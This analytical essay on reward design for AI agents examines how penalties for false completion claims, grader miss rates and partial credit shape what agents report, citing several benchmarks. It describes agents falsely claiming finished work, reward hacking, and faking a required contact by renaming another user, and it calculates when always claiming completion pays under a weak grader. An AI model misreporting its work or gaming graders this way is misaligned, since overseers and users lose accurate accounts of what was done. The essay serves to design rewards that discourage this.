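If the grader misses half of the false claims, a penalty of L = 4b sets the threshold at 0.6 instead of 0.8. With L = b, the threshold falls to zero, so the agent should claim completion whatever it has done. A weak grader can therefore cancel out a penalty that seems fair, and the four submissions that passed METR's tests show that graders do miss unfinished work. Penalties also make it more harmful for a grader to reject correct work. If this happens often, a careful agent will learn not to say that it has finished.

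A penalty also gives the agent a reason to check its work. Suppose an agent finishes 60 per cent of its tasks and can't tell which ones without a final check. If there is no penalty, it gains 0.6b on average by claiming completion every time. With a perfect check, it would claim only finished work and gain the same amount, so the check is worth nothing. If the penalty L equals b, claiming every time yields 0.6b − 0.4b = 0.2b, while checking first still yields 0.6b, so the check is worth 0.4b. If L = 4b, an agent that hasn't checked does best to claim nothing, so the check is worth the full 0.6b. The check would be worth more if the agent could also repair the problems it found.

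That incentive would be useful, because agents seem to check their work too little. *OSWORLD 2.0* lists skipped verification among the main reasons for failure, and the agents it tested spent less than 7 per cent of their effort recovering from mistakes.

This calculation shows which habits a reward would reinforce if training worked as intended, not what agents work out before they write a message. An agent that learned only its average success rate could apply one rule to every task. With L = b, an agent that finishes 68 per cent of its tasks would get more reward on average by always claiming completion, and one that finishes 21 per cent would get more by never claiming it. Neither agent's messages would help a user tell a finished task from an unfinished one. A developer should therefore also test whether the agent's claims differ between tasks it finished and tasks it did not.

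### What partial credit is good for

Partial credit is still useful when nobody uses it to decide whether the agent told the truth. On *VibeLifeBench*, Opus 5 passed 52.0 per cent of the single-stage checks in the first third of a task but only 37.7 per cent in the last third, and the other six models also declined by about 10 to 15 points. This suggests that agents lose track of earlier commitments as the simulated weeks pass. A developer could not learn this from a full-pass rate near zero.

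Partial credit is also useful in training. On APEX-Agents, each model attempted each task eight times. GPT-5.2 fully passed at least one attempt on 40.0 per cent of the tasks, the highest share of any model, and failed all eight on the other 60 per cent. Kimi K2 Thinking failed all eight on 85.6 per cent. A model rewarded only for full passes would learn nothing from a task it failed every time, but the share of criteria met can still distinguish the attempts if some met more criteria than others. Vidgen and colleagues recommend partial credit for training for this reason, although they use full passes for their leaderboard.

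They did not train an agent this way or measure how such a reward affects its claims. If the reward is only the share of checkpoints met, the expense-report agent gets 0.8 whichever message it sends, so this reward does not directly train it to change what it says. Training could still affect its claims indirectly if the grader sometimes credits work that only looks finished, which is how OpenAI explained o3's false claims. METR is similarly concerned that optimising agents for automatic scores may amplify reward hacking, where an agent earns the reward without doing the intended work.

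Under TheAgentCompany's formula, the last 2 points on the expense report are worth 0.60 of the score. If the score were used as a training reward, it might strongly encourage the agent to contact the finance director, but it might encourage the agent just as strongly to fake that contact, for example by renaming another user. A reward proportional to the points would encourage both less.

A developer could keep the partial reward and add a bonus b for a true claim of completion and a penalty L for a false one. With b = 0.1 and L = 0.4, the expense-report agent would get 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 with the unqualified message and 0.8 with the qualified one. If it also asked the finance director and then truthfully wrote "complete", it would get 1.1. The agent would still get more reward for each further step, but the false claim would halve its reward.
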